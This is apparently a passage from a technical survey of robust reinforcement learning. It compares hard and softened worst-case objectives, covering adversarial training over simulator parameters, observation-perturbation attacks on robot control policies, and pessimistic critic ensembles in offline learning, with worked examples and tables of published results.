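A common way to train against an adversary is to take turns. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, the agent trains against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against the fixed agent, and so on. Tanabe and colleagues show with a small example why this can fail. The agent chooses x to maximise, and the adversary chooses y to minimise, the function

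f(x, y) = y² − x² + αxy

The solution is x = y = 0, where neither side can gain by moving. The agent's best reply to a given y is x = (α/2)y, and the adversary's best reply to a given x is y = −(α/2)x. Each round of replies multiplies x by −(α/2)², so both sides move farther from the solution if α is greater than 2. For example, if α = 3 and x starts at 1, the adversary replies with y = −1.5, the agent with x = −2.25, and the adversary with y = 3.375.

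Small simultaneous gradient steps behave differently. With step size λ, the distance from the solution changes at each step by the factor

√( (1 − 2λ)² + α²λ² )

For α = 3 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.85, so the two sides spiral inwards. The factor stays below 1 as long as λ is smaller than 4/(4 + α²). This result does not carry over to neural networks, whose objective is not convex in the context, but it explains why M2TD3 moves the policy and the context together.

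A softmin over all values of y would remove the problem. With equal weights on a very wide range of y, the averaged softmin of f is −(1 + α²/4)x² plus a constant. This depends only on x, so gradient ascent with small enough steps finds x = 0. The exact minimum over y has the same shape, so the benefit comes from recomputing the adversary's reply at every policy update. For a softmin, this means evaluating many contexts at each update, which a critic that takes ω as an input can do without running the simulator.

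Tanabe and colleagues compared RARL with their own method, building both on DDPG, the simpler predecessor of TD3. Their method had a higher mean worst-case return on all 19 tasks. They attribute the difference to the optimisation strategy, but RARL's critic also lacks the context as an input, so the test does not separate the two causes. In a further test, the adversary pushed the robot with external forces, and they measured the worst case by training new adversaries against each finished policy. With both methods built on TD3, theirs (M2TD3) did better on all five tasks. On a one-legged hopper, for example, M2TD3 scored 2,640 against RARL's 820, although M2TD3's standard error was 840.

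### What the soft variant averages

Tanabe and colleagues noticed that plain training on random contexts sometimes had a better worst case than M2TD3, which is supposed to optimise it. They suspected that the max-min problem is simply harder to optimise than an average. Their remedy, SoftM2TD3, trains the policy on a weighted average over the candidates:

J_soft(θ) = Σ_k p_k J(θ, ω̂_k)

Here p_k is the share of recent updates in which candidate k was the worst. The critic and the search for bad contexts stay the same.

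Although the paper calls this a soft-min, it differs from all three operators discussed earlier. It has no sharpness β, and its weights depend on how often a candidate was the lowest, not by how much. With episodes of 1,000 steps, the weights reflect roughly the last thousand policy updates, so the objective reacts slowly when a different context becomes the worst. Like a softmin, this avoids sudden jumps in the gradient, but it does so by averaging over time.

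The paper describes SoftM2TD3 as close to M2TD3 if one candidate has nearly all the weight, but the replacement rule prevents that. When a candidate's share falls to 5 per cent, a random context replaces it and starts with a share of 20 per cent. With five candidates and episodes of normal length, the other four therefore always hold at least about 20 per cent of the weight between them, some of it on newly drawn random contexts. This means SoftM2TD3 always mixes worst-case training with training on random contexts.

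### Hard minimum, soft variant and random contexts compared

The main experiment used 19 tasks from six environments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with one to three uncertain parameters each. Tanabe and colleagues trained every method ten times per task. They tested each policy on a grid of ten values per parameter, with 30 episodes at each point, and took the lowest mean return as the worst case. One baseline was domain randomisation, which draws a random context for each episode and otherwise trains as usual, so it maximises the average return over the range.

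The soft variant has a higher mean worst-case return than the hard one on 9 tasks and a lower one on 10. The average return over the grid also splits 9 to 10. The worst-case gap is smaller than its standard error on 10 of the 19 tasks. It exceeds two standard errors only on the Hopper task with three uncertain parameters, where the hard minimum does better, and one such result is expected by chance among 19 comparisons. The table shows the worst-case returns, with standard errors, for some of the tasks where the methods differ most.

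| Task | Uncertain parameters | M2TD3 | SoftM2TD3 | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | Two masses | 4,130 ± 110 | 3,920 ± 140 | 1,640 ± 130 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | Friction, two masses | 930 ± 210 | 1,530 ± 230 | 1,090 ± 60 |
| Hopper 3 | Friction, two masses | 284 ± 25 | 198 ± 22 | 210 ± 35 |
| InvertedPendulum 2 | Two masses | 356 ± 132 | 136 ± 30 | 57 ± 2 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | Friction | 5,270 ± 120 | 5,070 ± 140 | 6,760 ± 180 |
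| Small Hopper 1 | Friction | 2,880 ± 320 | 2,230 ± 320 | 3,420 ± 110 |

The largest relative loss from softening is on InvertedPendulum 2, where the return falls from 356 to 136. The hard method's large standard error suggests that its results varied widely from run to run, so even this gap is uncertain. The soft variant did better in the worst case on all three HalfCheetah tasks with the wider ranges, but the gaps on two of them are within one standard error, which is too weak to conclude that softening suits HalfCheetah in particular.

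The last two rows matter more for the idea behind the soft variant. These tasks have a narrower range of friction than the other HalfCheetah and Hopper tasks, and domain randomisation has a clearly better worst case than M2TD3 on the first and a somewhat better one on the second. A policy that maximised the worst case could not do worse than domain randomisation on this measure, so M2TD3's shortfall must come from the optimisation. SoftM2TD3 was meant to fix this weakness, but its mean is even lower than M2TD3's on both tasks.

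Domain randomisation is a serious competitor elsewhere too. Its mean worst-case return is higher than M2TD3's on 6 of the 19 tasks, and its average return is higher on 13. It fails where a small part of the parameter range needs different behaviour from the rest. On the pendulum with one uncertain mass, its policies balanced the pole over most of the range but dropped it at low masses, so its worst-case return was 318, compared with 822 for M2TD3.

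The choice of range affected some tasks more than the choice of method did. On the Hopper, lowering the upper limit on friction from 3 to 2 raised M2TD3's worst-case return from 621 to 2,880. A designer who can rule out part of the range by measurement may gain more from doing so than from any change to the minimum in the objective.

The same experiment also compares two places to put the minimum. M3DDPG, a multi-agent learning method that Tanabe and colleagues adapted to these tasks, takes the worst context anew in every backup. The DDPG version of their own method, which keeps the context fixed, had the higher mean worst-case return on 17 of the 19 tasks. On the HalfCheetah with unknown friction, it averaged 2,240, compared with −130 for M3DDPG. All test episodes had fixed contexts, so M3DDPG was trained against a stronger adversary than the one used in testing.

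None of these runs uses a softmin with adjustable sharpness. An algorithm could test one with M2TD3's critic by evaluating J(θ, ω̂) for many contexts at each update and weighting each context by exp(−βJ). It would have to average over the recorded states before applying the softmin, because applying the softmin in each state first would let the adversary choose a different context for every state.

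### Averaging over the worst share of contexts

Conditional value at risk is another way to soften the minimum. At level u, it is the mean return over the worst share u of contexts, so it equals the ordinary average at u = 1 and approaches the minimum as u goes to zero. Equivalently, it is the lowest mean return an adversary can produce by reweighting the contexts without making any of them more than 1/u times as likely. The averaged softmin instead penalizes reweighting, with no fixed limit on how much more likely a context can become.

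The cube argument limits how far conditional value at risk can exceed the minimum. A cube that contains a share u of all contexts has sides of length D u^(1/d). If it lies next to the worst context, the return inside is at most m + LD u^(1/d). Conditional value at risk at level u is the mean return over the worst share u of contexts, so it cannot be higher than this. With LD = 1,000 and u = 0.1, it may exceed the minimum by up to 100 with one parameter and 464 with three. Keeping the three-parameter bound at 20, about the same as for the softmin at β = 1, requires a level of 8 in a million. A fixed level such as the worst 10 per cent offers less protection as the number of uncertain parameters grows.

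Uniform weights ignore what the designer knows about the contexts. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, start from recorded data and draw plausible transition models from a Bayesian posterior distribution, so that a model counts for more if it fits the data. Their objective is

(1 − λ) × mean return + λ × conditional value at risk

over these models, with λ between 0 and 1. This is again a worst case over weights. With λ = 0.5 and the worst 5 per cent of models, the adversary can make a model at most 10.5 times as likely and can take away at most half of its probability. Each model stays fixed for the whole run. In a cancer treatment, as Lobo and colleagues argue, the course of the disease shows how the patient responds to a drug, and an agent that expects a new patient model at every step cannot make use of this. The drawback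 is computational, since finding the best policy for this objective is NP-hard. The paper gives an exact integer program for small problems and an approximation by a rectangular robust problem for larger ones.

EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues proposed in 2016, applies conditional value at risk to simulator parameters. It draws random contexts and trains the policy only on the worst fraction of them. It doesn't need a critic that takes the context as input or a gradient with respect to ω. However, it discards much of the experience it collects, and it can train only on the bad contexts it happens to draw.

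### One policy for several uncertainty sets

EPOpt produces a policy for one uncertainty set. If the set is wide, the policy may be cautious everywhere, and a designer who later narrows the range has to train again. Xie and colleagues, whose paper contains the peg-insertion task, instead give the policy a description of the set as input, with a centre and a width for each parameter. Their algorithm, SIRSA, also narrows the set during an episode. Several neural networks predict the context from the most recent transitions, and the mean and spread of their predictions become the set's new centre and width. If those transitions carry no information about a parameter, such as the peg's size before the first attempt, the set should stay wide for that parameter.

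The policy then maximises conditional value at risk over the current set. For each state, the algorithm draws contexts from the set, sorts them by the critic's value and averages the lowest values. The critic assumes a fixed context, as in M2TD3, but the algorithm can select different bad contexts in different states.

Xie and colleagues trained ten policies per method. They tested the policies on 20 new uncertainty sets and took the lowest return among 50 random contexts from each set.

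| Method | Half-cheetah | Peg insertion |
|---|---|---|
| EPOpt | 2,272 ± 218 | 43.2 ± 5.4 |
| EPOpt with the set as an input | 3,806 ± 224 | 70.6 ± 3.6 |
| Set narrowed during the episode, average return | 3,774 ± 318 | 73.7 ± 4.3 |
| SIRSA | 4,146 ± 112 | 83.4 ± 4.5 |

Most of the improvement over EPOpt comes from giving the policy a narrower set. The last two rows differ only in whether the objective is average return or conditional value at risk, and the gain between them is 10 per cent on the half-cheetah and 13 per cent on peg insertion, or between one and two standard errors. EPOpt was at a disadvantage because it was trained for the full range, but on the half-cheetah it also did worse when tested on the full range, with a return of 1,516 against 3,360 for the version that takes the set as an input.

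These figures probably overstate the true worst case. The half-cheetah has eight uncertain parameters, and their ranges form a box with 256 corners. Fifty random contexts are unlikely to come near the worst corner.

The same paper also tests different levels of softness within a single algorithm, SIRSA. On peg insertion, SIRSA did best at a level of 0.5, the lowest of the four levels tested being 0.25. Xie and colleagues say that lower levels can make the policy too cautious. The test shows that more emphasis on bad contexts is not always better, but it doesn't show how a smooth objective compares with an exact worst case, because it did not include the hard minimum.

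### Adding one worst context at a time

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, avoid training against an adversary altogether. Their incremental worst-case search, IWOCS, starts with one context and trains an ordinary, non-robust agent for it. It then searches for the context in which the resulting policy does worst, trains another ordinary agent for that context, and adds it to a list. The combined policy picks the action with the highest value of

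Q(s, a) = min_j Q*_j(s, a)

where Q*_j contains the optimal action values for context j on the list. The procedure stops when the combined policy earns in its worst context what this formula predicts. Because the list is short, the hard minimum costs almost nothing, and no gradient has to pass through the search for a bad context.

The formula relies on results for rectangular uncertainty sets, but a set of simulator parameters is usually not rectangular, as Zouitine and colleagues note for their own test tasks. The estimates can only fall as the list grows, so they converge, but not necessarily to the right value. In the earlier example, a hidden context determines which of two actions leads to the reward. At γ = 0.9, the optimal agent for each context has a value of 4.74 from the start, and choosing the wrong action once reduces this to 3.84. The minimum over both contexts is therefore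 3.84 for either action. However, a policy that always takes the same action gets no reward in one of the contexts, and one that tosses a coin at every visit guarantees only 2.37. Continuing the search does not help, because both contexts are already on the list. The error arises because each Q*_j describes an agent that knows its context.

The version for robots makes this assumption more realistic. For each context on the list, a neural network predicts the next state, and IWOCS uses an agent's values only if the network for that agent's context predicted the latest transition well. If no network did, IWOCS uses a policy trained by domain randomisation. The combined policy can therefore identify a context from the robot's movements and switch to a suitable agent, which a policy from M2TD3 cannot do.

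Zouitine and colleagues tested IWOCS on 11 of the tasks from the 2022 experiment, those with two or three uncertain parameters and the wider ranges. They scaled the worst-case returns so that ordinary TD3, trained in a single context, scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. IWOCS averaged 1.88, or 2.04 when a grid search replaced the evolutionary search for the worst context. Domain randomisation averaged 0.70. The two Hopper tasks, where IWOCS scored 6.34 and 4.64, raised its mean considerably. Its median was 1.12, and it did much worse than M2TD3 on the two Ant tasks, scoring −0.27 and 0.43. IWOCS also trains its agents with soft actor-critic instead of TD3, so part of the difference may come from the underlying algorithm.

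SoftM2TD3 scores 0.96 in this comparison, practically the same as the hard version. Zouitine and colleagues took the results for every method except their own from the 2022 paper, so this figure is not independent confirmation.

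## Softened minima over perturbed observations and ensembles of critics

The value target also includes a minimum in two problems where the transition model is not in doubt. An adversary may distort the agent's observations, or the agent may train several critics and use the lowest estimate because each may be wrong.

### Worst-case value under false observations

Suppose a sensor fault or an attacker replaces the true state s with a nearby observation s̃. The agent then draws its action from π(· | s̃), but the environment still moves on from s. The adversary may choose any s̃ in a ball B(s), usually all observations in which no coordinate is off by more than ε. For a fixed policy, the worst-case action value satisfies

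Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E_s′[ min_{s̃ ∈ B(s′)} Σ_a′ π(a′ | s̃) Q(s′, a′) ]

The critic receives the true state, and only the policy receives the perturbed one. The backup is a γ-contraction for the same reason that the backup with uncertain transitions is one.

In *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with two bridges over a valley. The short, narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the longer, wide one is better in fog. An agent can learn this only if its values include the long-term effect of misperception.

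Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating one because the agent can receive the same observation in several true states. If it should turn left in one state and right in another, any change to its behaviour at that observation helps in one and hurts in the other.

Even evaluating a policy takes a lot of computation. The minimum is taken through the policy network, so finding it is a non-convex problem, and every next state in a training batch needs its own search. Random search works poorly in high dimensions. Suppose the value falls in proportion to the sum of the errors in all coordinates. For the 17 numbers that the simulated half-cheetah observes, the worst of 64 uniformly random perturbations typically causes about a third of the largest possible drop. For an Atari agent, which usually observes four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, the worst of 64 causes less than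 1 per cent of the largest possible drop. Gradient search does better, but each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the policy and the critic.

Another option is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker usually learns from trajectories of the current policy, which become outdated as soon as the policy changes.

### Bounding the action instead of finding the attack

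In 2022, Liang, Sun and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, proposed a method that needs no trained attacker, WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning). It relies on the fact that a false observation does harm only through the action it causes. Convex relaxation, a technique that carries upper and lower limits through a network layer by layer, gives a range for each component of the policy's output over the whole ball. This costs only a constant multiple of an ordinary forward pass. Let Â(s′) be the set of all actions within these ranges. A second critic then learns from the target

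r + γ min_{a′ ∈ Â(s′)} Q(s′, a′)

With a few discrete actions, the program finds the minimum by comparing them. For continuous actions, it takes 50 gradient steps, but it searches over a handful of joint torques instead of a whole observation. Because the attack does not change how the environment responds to an action, the critic can learn from stored transitions.

Â contains every action an attacker can cause, so the exact fixed point is a lower bound on the worst-case value. The bound may be loose because the ranges treat each action component separately. If an attack can only switch a robot's two motors between (1, 0) and (0, 1), Â also contains (0, 0), which may make the robot fall over. In practice, errors in the learned critic and an incomplete search can push the estimate above the true worst case.

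Liang and colleagues train the policy to maximise a combination of its ordinary and worst-case values. They add a penalty for changing its action under small perturbations, with more weight on states where a wrong action loses more reward. On a simulated walking robot, they report that their method earned 20 per cent more reward under the strongest attack than the best earlier method, which trains an attacker, and needed about half the samples and running time.

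### Soft and epsilon worst-case adversaries

Nakanishi and colleagues soften the minimum over observations. The designer specifies a noise distribution p(s̃ | s), for example a Gaussian around the true state, and the adversary pays for departing from it. If the price is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the result is an averaged softmin with the noise probabilities as weights, as it was for an adversary on transitions. The target becomes

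r − (γ/β) log [ (1/N) Σ_j exp(−βV(s′, s̃_j)) ]

Here s̃₁, …, s̃_N are random draws from p(· | s′), and V(s′, s̃) is the value of being in s′ while acting on the observation s̃. The paper uses a temperature of 1/β and N = 64.

This softmin is much easier to estimate than entropic risk over transitions, because the average inside the logarithm is over noise that the designer has chosen. The program can draw 64 perturbed copies of any stored next state without interacting with the environment. The average over real next states stays outside the logarithm, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of it.

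The method builds on soft actor-critic, so V also includes its bonus for random behaviour. To improve the policy, the method draws N perturbed copies of the current state, weights each by exp(−βV(s, s̃_j)), and raises the weighted average value while holding the weights fixed. With N = 1, this reduces to ordinary training on noisy observations.

The epsilon worst-case adversary uses the target

r + γ [ (1 − κ) × average of V over the ball + κ × minimum of V over the ball ]

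This has the form of the R-contamination backup, with κ in place of R. Nakanishi and colleagues arrive at it from another family of divergences, the α-divergences. For a strongly negative α, the adversary's distribution peaks sharply at the worst observation and stays close to the noise distribution elsewhere. They replace the peak with a fixed weight κ, which the designer sets directly. The program approximates the minimum with five gradient steps, once for the critic and once for the policy.

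For a fixed policy, both backups are γ-contractions. The guarantee for policy improvement is weaker because it assumes that the adversary keeps its current behaviour. Under that assumption, the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state, but in reality the adversary responds to the new policy. The theorem also assumes that some policy, under attack, produces the ideal action distribution in every true state. Such a policy may not exist when several states share an observation.

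### How the softened adversaries performed

The main comparison is with SA-SAC, which adds a smoothness penalty to soft actor-critic. The penalty measures the largest change in the policy's action distribution over the ball, but not how much that change reduces reward. Nakanishi and colleagues tuned the penalty's weight so that, without attacks, SA-SAC performed about as well as their own methods. They also built a soft actor-critic version of WocaR-RL, the only baseline with a hard worst-case value. It worked on small pendulum tasks, but on the four main tasks its performance collapsed during training as the attack grew, because the worst-case values fell too low, so they give no scores for it.

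The table shows median returns over 16 training runs under attacks based on Gaussian noise. The soft attack has the same sharpness as the training adversary, β = 0.25. The harder attack always picks the worst of 64 noisy observations.

| Task | Soft attack: smoothness penalty | Soft attack: soft adversary | Worst of 64: smoothness penalty | Worst of 64: soft adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,321 | 6,026 | 1,804 | 2,660 |
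| Hopper | 2,626 | 3,160 | 1,416 | 568 |
| Walker2d | 4,753 | 5,005 | 1,150 | 811 |
| Ant | 2,637 | 3,940 | 935 | 1,339 |

Training with the soft adversary gave better results on all four tasks under the attack used in training, but worse results on two of them under the harder attack. A softened adversary at this sharpness is therefore not a good substitute for the hard minimum. The general error bound is also too loose to justify the substitution. A softmin over 64 samples is at most log(64)/0.25 ≈ 16.6 above their minimum, but at the γ = 0.99 used here this error can add up to about 1,650 at the fixed point. The HalfCheetah agent earns about 7.7 per step, so its discounted value is only about 770.

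On HalfCheetah without attacks, the soft-adversary version of soft actor-critic earned 7,721, compared with 13,111 for the unmodified version. On Walker2d, the values diverged in two or three of eight runs. The fix was to keep each target between the 20th and 80th percentiles of its perturbed samples and to drop the softmin weights from the policy update. Because the percentile limits stop the target from approaching the lowest samples, the Walker2d results provide little evidence about the softmin.

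For the epsilon worst-case adversary, the hardest tests were SA-RL and PA-AD, two attackers that use reinforcement learning. Their perturbations stay within a ball around the true observation.

| Task | SA-RL: smoothness penalty | SA-RL: epsilon adversary | PA-AD: smoothness penalty | PA-AD: epsilon adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,065 | 5,501 | 1,785 | 5,328 |
| Hopper | 3,130 | 3,149 | 3,141 | 3,243 |
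| Walker2d | 5,741 | 5,225 | 5,474 | 5,283 |
| Ant | 3,027 | 2,821 | 1,173 | 4,034 |

The gains on HalfCheetah and against PA-AD on Ant are large, and the other differences are small. These results are not clear evidence for softening, because κ rose during training from 0 to either 0.8 or 1, whichever worked better on the task, and at κ = 1 the target is the hard minimum. The experiment supports gradually increasing the adversary's strength more than using a soft final objective.

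It also suggests that a hard minimum alone did not make the WocaR-RL variant collapse. In another test, the epsilon adversary stayed in the critic's target but not in the policy update. Training collapsed on Ant because the policy never learned to act well under the attacks that lowered its values.

### What a penalty guarantees about the worst case

Smoothness penalties have a theoretical justification, which Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct and extend. Let J be a policy's ordinary return and J_wc its return under the best possible attack. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, then

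J − J_wc ≤ 2r_max/(1 − γ)² · E_s[ TV(s) ]

where TV(s) is the total variation distance between the policy's action distributions in s with and without the attack. The average runs over the states that the policy visits when nobody attacks it.

With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 20,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when the attack shifts less than 0.5% of the action probability on average. The bound also limits only the gap, not the worst-case return itself. For example, a policy that ignores its observations has no gap but may still have a low return.

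Andam and colleagues derive similar bounds for two other methods. One is Radial, which trains the policy on its loss under the worst permitted action probabilities. Its bound has two terms. The first estimates how much reward the attacked actions lose in the states the policy normally visits. The second is a smoothness penalty that accounts for the attack leading the agent to different states.

The bound for WocaR-RL is less informative than it looks. It reads

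J − J_wc ≤ −E[A_wc]/(1 − γ) + 2B

where B is the right-hand side of the first bound. A_wc is the advantage of the agent's own action over the attacked one, if the attack continues from the next step onwards. By a standard identity, E[A_wc]/(1 − γ) is exactly the gap J − J_wc. The inequality therefore states that the gap is at most 2B minus the gap, which is the first bound again. Andam and colleagues treat it as a theoretical reason to combine WocaR-RL with a smoothness penalty, but it adds no guarantee that the penalty alone does not give.

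They also point out that a fixed penalty weight is a constant Lagrange multiplier. They instead require J_wc to stay above a threshold and raise the weight whenever the policy violates this constraint. Because the program cannot measure J_wc directly, it uses the bounds instead. Where a bound is loose, the constraint may make the policy much smoother than it needs to be to meet the threshold.

### The lowest of several critics

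A learned critic overestimates the value of some actions and underestimates others, and a policy trained to maximize these estimates favors the overestimated actions. A common remedy is to train two critics and use the lower estimate in the target. Nakanishi and colleagues needed this minimum for stable learning even though their targets were already pessimistic about observations.

The problem is worse in offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed dataset and cannot test its estimate of an action by trying it. SAC-N (An et al., 2021) therefore takes the minimum over N critics, where N is often large.

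Suppose the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows how far three ways of combining the critics' estimates fall below the true value on average.

| Rule | 2 critics | 100 critics | 1,000 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard minimum | 0.56 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Averaged softmin, β = 1 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.56 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

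The hard minimum keeps falling as critics are added, roughly in proportion to √(2 log N). Adding critics to measure uncertainty more precisely therefore also makes the agent more pessimistic. At γ = 0.99, an understatement of 2.51 in every backup lowers the learned values by nearly 250. The effect is weaker in practice, because critics trained on the same data make similar errors. The averaged softmin and the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation settle at a fixed level of pessimism, which the designer sets through β or the multiple. A summed softmin would keep falling, because it lies log(N)/β below the averaged one.

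With two critics, the mean minus one standard deviation is exactly the minimum. With more, the two can differ greatly, because unusually high estimates also increase the standard deviation. If four critics estimate 10 and a fifth 30, the mean is 14 and the standard deviation is 8. Subtracting two standard deviations gives −2, far below every estimate, whereas the minimum is 10 and the averaged softmin at β = 1 is 10.2. Raising the highest estimate can therefore lower the result, as with the Boltzmann average, so the usual contraction proof does not apply.

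A deduction proportional to the standard deviation has a practical advantage when reward scales vary, because it doubles when all rewards double. A softmin with small β deducts about β/2 times the variance, so its deduction quadruples unless the designer also halves β.

### A set of plausible values

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the minimum over critics with a minimum over an uncertainty set. "Epistemic" refers to uncertainty that comes from limited data and not from chance in the environment. Each critic supplies a vector q with one value for every action in a state. The set U(s) contains the vectors that the method regards as plausible, and the value of the state is

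min_{q ∈ U(s)} Σ_a π(a | s) q(a)

plus the usual entropy bonus. SAC-N corresponds to a box, which combines the lowest estimate for each action even if the estimates come from different critics. The convex hull of the vectors, the smallest convex set that contains them, forces the adversary to use one critic's estimates, or a mixture of several, for all actions together.

Suppose one critic values two actions at 10 and 0, another values them at 0 and 10, and the policy chooses each action with equal probability. The policy's worst-case value is 0 under the box but 5 under the hull, because each critic values this policy at 5. For a policy that always takes the same action, the two sets give the same value. The hull therefore favors hedging between actions that the critics value differently. This fits the finding that policies trained with the box had lower entropy than those trained with the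 other sets.

An ellipsoid around the critics' mean vector μ gives

Σ_a π(a | s) μ(a) − k √(πᵀCπ)

where C is the covariance matrix of their estimates. This is the mean minus k standard deviations of the policy's value. Chenreddy and Delage choose k so that the ellipsoid contains 90 per cent of the critics, which reduces the influence of outliers.

They also replace the ensemble with an epinet, a single network whose estimates vary with an additional random input. If the output is linear in this input, the covariance can be computed from the network without sampling. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, a training epoch took 0.10 seconds with the epinet, 0.35 with SAC-N and 0.56 with an ellipsoid around an ensemble.

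The epinet version sets k² to the 90 per cent quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per action, so k is about 2.1 for two actions, 2.8 for four and 5.1 for the full set of 18 Atari actions. Pessimism no longer depends on the number of critics, but it grows with the number of actions even though the policy's value is a single number.

Disagreement between critics is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. All critics fit the same target, so a perfect fit would make them agree on the recorded state-action pairs, however few there are. Chenreddy and Delage note that the method needs early stopping or some other regularisation to prevent this. The epinet instead adds random noise to its targets and includes a fixed random network that keeps estimates varied where data are scarce.

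### Results from fixed datasets

The tests used datasets of three sizes from policies with three attitudes to risk. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour, and 100 is the optimal return on the two small tabular tasks and the return of a reference policy on the two control tasks. The table gives scores averaged over the three kinds of data, using the ensemble version of the ellipsoid.

| Task | Data | SAC-N | Convex hull | Ellipsoid | Policy that collected the data |
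|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 10 transitions per state | 84 ± 3 | 86 ± 2 | 90 ± 2 | 93 ± 2 |
| CartPole | 1,000 transitions | 76 ± 3 | 74 ± 2 | 79 ± 2 | 90 ± 2 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 transitions | 69 ± 2 | 74 ± 2 | 97 ± 2 | 89 ± 3 |
| LunarLander | 100,000 transitions | 98 ± 2 | 100 ± 2 | 104 ± 1 | 89 ± 3 |

The ellipsoid helped most on LunarLander with little data. On the first two tasks, every method did worse than the policy that had collected the data, so imitating that policy would have been better. Chenreddy and Delage report gains of up to 75 per cent over SAC-N with little data, but a gain of that size occurs only on RiverSwim, the other tabular task, with data from the risk-seeking policy. There the score rose from 37 to 64 with the hull and to 66 with the ellipsoid. Averaged over all three kinds of data, the RiverSwim score rose from 47 to 60.

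The epinet version scored higher than SAC-N on each of five Atari games. It had the best mean on Seaquest and Hero, but it led the strongest established offline method by only 2 points on each. With three training runs and standard deviations of 5 or 6, those leads may be due to chance.

### Wrong estimates and changed environments

Pessimism about critics should disappear as data accumulate if the agent will work in the environment its data came from. With 1,000 transitions per state, SAC-N and all the structured sets scored between 97 and 100 on the tabular tasks.

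An agent that will face an environment different from its training environment needs a deduction from its value estimates that remains even when its critics are perfectly trained. In the running example with three next states, perfectly trained critics all give the nominal value of 7.9, so their minimum is also 7.9, whereas the worst-case expectation under R-contamination is still 6.52. Chenreddy and Delage test every policy in the environment that produced its dataset, so their results concern only estimation error. In the work of Nakanishi and colleagues, the agents receive false observations, but the physics of the robots never changes.

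An ensemble can represent changes in the environment if its members learn from different environments. If each critic is trained in a simulator with a different friction, the critics' estimates continue to differ however much data they receive. Taking the lowest estimate in every backup then amounts to assuming that an adversary may change the friction at each step.
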